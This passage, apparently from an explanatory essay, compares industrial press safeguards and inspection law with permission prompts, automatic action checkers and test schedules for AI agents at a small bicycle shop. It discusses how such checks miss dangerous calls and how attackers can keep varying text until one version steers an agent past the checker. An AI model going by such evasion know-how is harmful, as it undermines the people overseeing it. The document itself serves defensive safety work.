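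But factories do sometimes replace a guard that people keep removing with a safeguard that obstructs them less. The 2006 researchers suggested light curtains in place of some guards for this reason. Similarly, a prompt can be removed if something else would stop the harmful action it was meant to catch. When the shop stopped asking about commands in the sandbox, it lost no protection because the sandbox limited the damage they could do. If the owner raised the limit on unapproved refunds from 20 a day to 200 because the prompts were annoying, the shop would be giving up protection for convenience, unless the refund program's own check was reliable enough to justify the higher limit.

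Yan found that fewer prompts can mean less protection. A third group in that experiment set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But the share of unrequested actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for people who decided on every action, and the rules didn't reliably save time, counting setup.

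Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, they had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under allow rules. The three groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why these participants approved more. For the shop, a "never" rule on deleting backups would protect them better than another prompt.

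Software that learns to answer permission prompts by copying the user will grant too much access if the user does. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a model that predicted people's choices with 94.4 percent accuracy when it was confident. That figure measures agreement with users, and the same study found that users tend to grant too much.

An automatic check can increase or reduce protection, depending on what it replaces. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks altogether, which would have left them with no protection. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and people in the rest catch only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, prompts stop about 10 percent overall, assuming that such commands are equally common in both groups. Even a mediocre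 check would improve on that. But somebody who reads nine prompts a month with care, as the shop's owner now does, would lose some protection by replacing them with an automatic check.

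## Inspecting the safeguards and reporting incidents

A safeguard can also fail without tampering. A relay can stick, a brake lining can wear thin, or the software that checks an agent's actions can crash, and work may continue as before. Engineers design press controls so that a fault stops the machine, and inspectors test for faults the controls can't detect.

### When part of a safeguard breaks

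OSHA's press rule requires "control reliability" on part-revolution presses where operators put their hands between the dies to feed the press and rely on a two-hand control, a light curtain or certain movable barriers. A failure inside the control system must not prevent the press from stopping, but it must block the next stroke, as a fault in a light curtain must. The system must also indicate the failure, or a simple test must reveal it.

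A burst air line or an electrical failure stops the ram because the brake needs outside power to release. Wear is harder to detect because it slows the brake only slightly each week. The brake monitor blocks the next stroke when stopping takes too long, so it needs a strict limit to catch this gradual change. On presses where the light curtain starts the stroke, OSHA lets the stopping time grow by no more than 10 percent or 10 milliseconds, whichever is longer. For a press that stops in 0.20 seconds, the allowed increase is 0.02 seconds, in which a hand moving at OSHA's assumed speed travels about an inch and a quarter.

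A press with a miswired light curtain cut off three of a worker's fingers when its controls allowed a second stroke. In its bulletin on the accident, OSHA concluded that a control-reliable system should have stopped the machine.

The maintenance staff had a chance to find the fault after the harmless double stroke four days earlier, but they only replaced a timer. A press that double-cycles only occasionally will seem fine after almost any repair, so normal running was poor evidence that they had found the cause. After the amputation, the employer's electrician tested the timer contacts, limit switches and relays before the press went back into service.

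A second light curtain might not have helped, because an electrician using the same incorrect diagram could have miswired both. Two automatic checks that use the same model may also make the same mistake.

### How often a safety function may fail

Any control system can fail, so engineers specify how often it may fail dangerously. The international standard ISO 13849 sorts safety functions, such as stopping the ram when a hand crosses the beams, into five performance levels. Certifico reproduces the range of dangerous failure rates for each level, and the last column of the table converts these rates for a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year.

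| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 5 to 50 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 50 to 170 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 170 to 500 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 500 to 5,000 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 5,000 to 50,000 years |

The revised standard calls this measure an average frequency instead of a probability, which DGUV says makes no technical difference. The level a machine needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. A hand-fed press rates worst on all three, so it needs level e. A company with 1,000 such presses should still expect a dangerous failure every 5 to 50 years, although the failure would injure somebody only if a hand was in the way.

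An agent's action check falls far short of these levels. Suppose ten dangerous calls a month reach the bicycle shop's checker and it misses 17 percent of them, as an earlier version of Anthropic's check did with real mistakes. It would miss one about every 420 hours, while even level a allows at most one failure in 10,000 hours. The comparison is rough, because the performance levels cover failures of the control system, and a checker can miss a dangerous call even when its software is working. But the gap is large enough that the shop shouldn't rely on the checker alone for anything it can't undo.

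### What a press inspection tests

Under Britain's *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998*, the employer appoints in writing the person who does the short inspection early in each working period. The inspector must be competent, or a trainee under the direct supervision of a competent person. The inspector tests every guard and device in position on the press, then signs a certificate with the date and time. The certificate stays at or near the press until the next one replaces it.

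After a die change that disturbed a guard or device, the toolsetter may try out the new tools first, but production has to wait for a new signature.

HSE's *Procedures for daily inspection and testing of mechanical power presses* begins with checks made while the power is off. The inspector looks for bent or missing bars, checks that fixed guards can't be removed without a tool, and makes sure nobody can reach the dies from any side. With the power on, the inspector tests each safeguard by trying to trigger it.

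To test a light curtain, the inspector passes a test piece slowly through the full height of the beams, close to each column and in the middle. The curtain has to detect the piece the whole way down. The inspector then starts a stroke and puts the test piece into the beams, and the dies must stop without apparent delay. If any test fails, the inspector switches the press off, isolates it, attaches a warning label and tells the supervisor and operators. Nobody may use the press until someone has fixed it.

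Operations Engineer's *Power of the press* explains that the less frequent thorough examinations include routinely dismantling friction clutches, because a worn part hidden inside could cause an unintended stroke. The examiner must tell the employer immediately about any defect that is or could become dangerous, and send a copy of the report to the enforcing authority.

### The American decision to keep fewer records

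American employers must test a mechanical power press's clutch and brake, antirepeat feature and single-stroke mechanism at least once a week, unless the press has both control reliability and a brake monitor. Until 2014, they also had to keep a signed record of every weekly test. OSHA's *Record Requirements in the Mechanical Power Presses Standard* (2013) abolished those records but kept the tests. It also made explicit that employers must finish any necessary repair before using the press, and it still required a signed record of the repair. OSHA (2014) confirmed the change's effective date.

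The records had reminded employers to test, shown workers that the press was safe and given government inspectors evidence. OSHA decided that all of this could be done without them. An employer who tests at the start of every Monday's first shift needs no reminder. Workers can watch the test or ask about it, and government inspectors can interview staff and examine the press. OSHA estimated that the change would save 613,600 hours of paperwork, which is just under five minutes a record for 191,750 presses with about 40 records a year each.

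OSHA offered no data on whether presses with complete records had fewer failures or injuries. Its argument is plausible for a press that an inspector can examine today, but weaker when the inspector needs to know what happened months ago, because a mechanic may not remember whether anyone tested the brake in a particular week. Signed records can be unreliable too, since people can sign without testing.

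An agent's owner can avoid most of this trade-off, because a test program can record its own results with almost no extra work. OSHA's emphasis on repairs is still useful, because nobody will read 365 identical passes. The program should store the passes and send the owner only the failures.

### Trials in small metalworking shops

Two American programmes tested whether inspections and advice could improve machine guarding in small firms. *Profile of machine safety in small metal fabrication businesses* reported that none of 824 machines met every critical safety requirement at the start of the Minnesota Machine Guarding Study.

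*A Randomized, Controlled Intervention of Machine Guarding and Related Safety Programs* (Parker, Brosseau and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial that randomly divided 40 Minnesota shops into two groups. Managers in both groups received a report on their shop's hazards. In one group, committees of managers and employees also had four hours of training from an experienced machinist. A year later, the average guarding score had risen from 62.6 to 67.7 out of 100 with the training and from 63.6 to 67.6 without it. The difference between the groups was not significant. Because every shop received a report, the trial can't show how much the scores would have risen without any help.

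The shops that started with the lowest scores improved most. Extreme scores tend to move closer to the average on a second measurement, which could explain part of this. The researchers thought this explanation unlikely because the better shops didn't get worse. But if all the shops improved by about five points, the same effect would make the gains larger at the bottom and smaller at the top, which is what they found.

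The National Machine Guarding Program was larger but had no comparison group in its results. Parker (2017) reports in *Machine Guarding* that safety consultants from two insurers visited each shop four times over a year and inspected 12 randomly chosen machines at the beginning and end. In the 160 shops that finished, the average machine guarding score rose from 73 to 79 percent and the average safety management score from 43 to 59 percent. Shops that set up a joint committee of managers and workers improved more. The consultants scored the shops they had advised, so they may have been inclined to see progress.

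These trials measured the condition of the machines and the safety programmes, and neither showed that injuries fell. Parker had planned to measure injuries through compensation claims, but shops with better starting scores did not have significantly fewer claims, so a before-and-after comparison would not have been meaningful. Shops with the lowest guarding scores had 0.25 machine-related claims a year per 100 full-time workers, and those with the highest had 0.49. That difference could easily be chance, since 74 percent of the shops with claims data had no machine-related claims. The data were too sparse to show whether good guarding prevents injuries.

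At the bicycle shop, too, a perfect inspection score is evidence only about the safeguards. The owner still needs the monthly sample of customers' refunds to find out how many were wrong.

### A test schedule for the shop's agent

When the checker is down, every call that needs its verdict has to wait. The tools themselves should enforce this. For instance, the mail program should reject any message that arrives without a verdict. The agent can still edit code in the sandbox during an outage, which gives people less reason to switch the check off.

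The closest thing to HSE's test piece is a planted request that the safeguards should refuse but that would do no harm if they let it through. Each night, a program could send three of these along the same route as the agent's real calls:

- a refund for an invented customer who paid for shipping only once
- an email giving that customer's address to another invented customer, whose inbox belongs to the owner
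- a connection to an outside server that the owner controls but hasn't approved

The program sends some of the requests at the start of a session, some after hours of work and some through a child agent, just as the inspector tests the curtain in three places. It also includes a correct refund, because a checker that refused everything would pass the other tests. If a test fails, the owner follows the factory procedure by switching the agent off, isolating it, telling the staff and keeping it off until somebody has found the cause.

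The bookkeeper can also test the owner by planting a wrong list of refunds among the month's approval requests. The refund program discards the list whatever the owner answers. People in the earlier experiments seemed to catch more when bad requests were common, so planting one occasionally may also help the owner stay alert, though none of those experiments tested this.

A new model, tool or prompt is like a new die in a press, because safeguards that fitted the old setup may leave a gap in the new one. Even improving a safeguard can open a gap. When Anthropic strengthened its check, the new version missed about 2 percent of the attacks that the old one had caught. A supplier may also update a model without the owner noticing, so the log for every call should include the versions of the agent's model and the checker, where the supplier provides them.

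| When | What the shop tests | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | Whether the checker answers | The tools refuse calls that need a verdict |
| Every night | Planted requests | The agent stays off until somebody finds the cause |
| After any change of model, tool, prompt or checker rule | 300 varied requests on the test site | The shop keeps the old version, or keeps the agent off |
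| Every six months | Credentials, allow rules and a restored backup, examined by someone who didn't set them up | The owner makes the repair before the agent runs again |

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the checker blocks the dangerous request in all of n independent tests. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

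(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to a shop where ten dangerous calls a month reach the checker.

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate could be as high as | Dangerous calls missed per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 12 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.6 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.2 |
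| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.12 |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 tests. The owner can't repair that case and then count the other 299 tests as a run with no misses, because the repair creates a new version and the count starts again.

Performance level e requires dangerous failures to occur less than once in 10 million hours. By the same formula, showing this by running a press would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous running. Engineers instead calculate the level from failure data for the parts and from how the circuit combines and tests them. A language model has no comparable parts list, so its owner depends much more on testing it as a whole.

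The tests also have to be independent and resemble the real dangers. Repeating three planted requests for 100 nights produces 300 passes but covers only three situations. Those passes are good evidence that the checker was switched on, but not that it would catch 99 percent of other dangerous calls. The 300 varied requests are a better test, provided the owner doesn't keep adjusting the checker's rules until all of them pass. Keeping 100 of them out of any adjustments would preserve a fair test, with a bound of 3 percent on the miss rate.

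Attackers also break the assumption because, unlike a faulty brake, they can vary the text they use to steer the agent until a version works. Three hundred clean tests can't rule out a true miss rate of 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and 300 attempts would raise the chance to 95 percent. Real attackers may need fewer attempts, because they learn from each refusal. Limiting attempts and stopping the agent after a few refusals therefore give the shop protection that a good average score doesn't.

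If the supplier updates the model every month and the shop runs 30 varied tests between updates, the bound never falls below 10 percent, even after years without a failure. Results for the old version are some reason for optimism about the new one, but the formula does not count them. The shop therefore has to run the large set of tests after each update instead of spreading it over the year.

### Machine learning in machine safeguards

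The same problem will soon arise under European law in factories, where a camera with a trained model may determine whether a person is too close to a machine. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, which IBF Solutions lists as a correction of the original date, 14 January. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), includes software in its definition of a safety component.

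The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The regulation's definitions don't explain the quoted phrase. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that it could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also those that stopped learning after training. Most current systems are of the second kind, so the narrower reading would exclude them from this requirement.

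A model that keeps learning gradually stops being the model the assessor tested, which is a reason to treat it differently from a fixed model. But a fixed model can also make mistakes that no test covered, which is an argument for having an outsider examine both.

The Commission's more detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery may not arrive until August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Machine builders may therefore have to arrange outside assessments for up to a year and a half before those requirements exist. The regulation doesn't cover the bicycle shop's agent, since machinery under it generally has at least one moving part.

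### Near misses and the duty to report

An unintended second stroke of a press is a useful warning even when it hurts nobody, but OSHA's press rule requires a report only after an injury. Britain's rule is better in this respect because the authority learns of dangerous defects that an examiner finds, even if nobody has been hurt. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the Commission also considers serious "close calls" when it decides which kinds of machinery need stricter assessment.

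Laws on AI incidents mostly concern large developers and serious harm. The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

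A wrong refund or a lost order at the bicycle shop would be far too small for any of these. Privacy law is more likely to apply if the agent sends one customer's address to another. Under the EU's data protection regulation, for example, which took effect in 2018, a business has 72 hours to notify the authority of a breach that puts people at risk.

A shop that runs AI agents can keep its own log of near misses, modeled on OSHA's injury form. That form covers the worker's task, the press's clutch and safeguard, how the operator started the stroke, and the cause of the accident. The shop's version would record the task, the model and checker versions, the safeguards that were on, whether a person or an allow rule let the tool call through, and the suspected cause.

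Suppose the log shows that an email went out at 2:00 a.m. while the checker was down. The message was correct, so no customer complained. Restarting the checker would restore normal service but, like replacing the timer on the press, it would not explain why the mail program sent a message that had no verdict. The owner should switch the checker off on the test site and try to send another message. The entry stays open until the test shows that no message goes out while the checker is off.

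If a supplier's product is at fault, the supplier needs to know too. The press manufacturer's electrician corrected the light curtain's wiring diagram only after the amputation, and other factories may have installed the device from the same diagram. Similarly, another Railway customer had lost a volume to an immediate deletion shortly before PocketOS lost its database.
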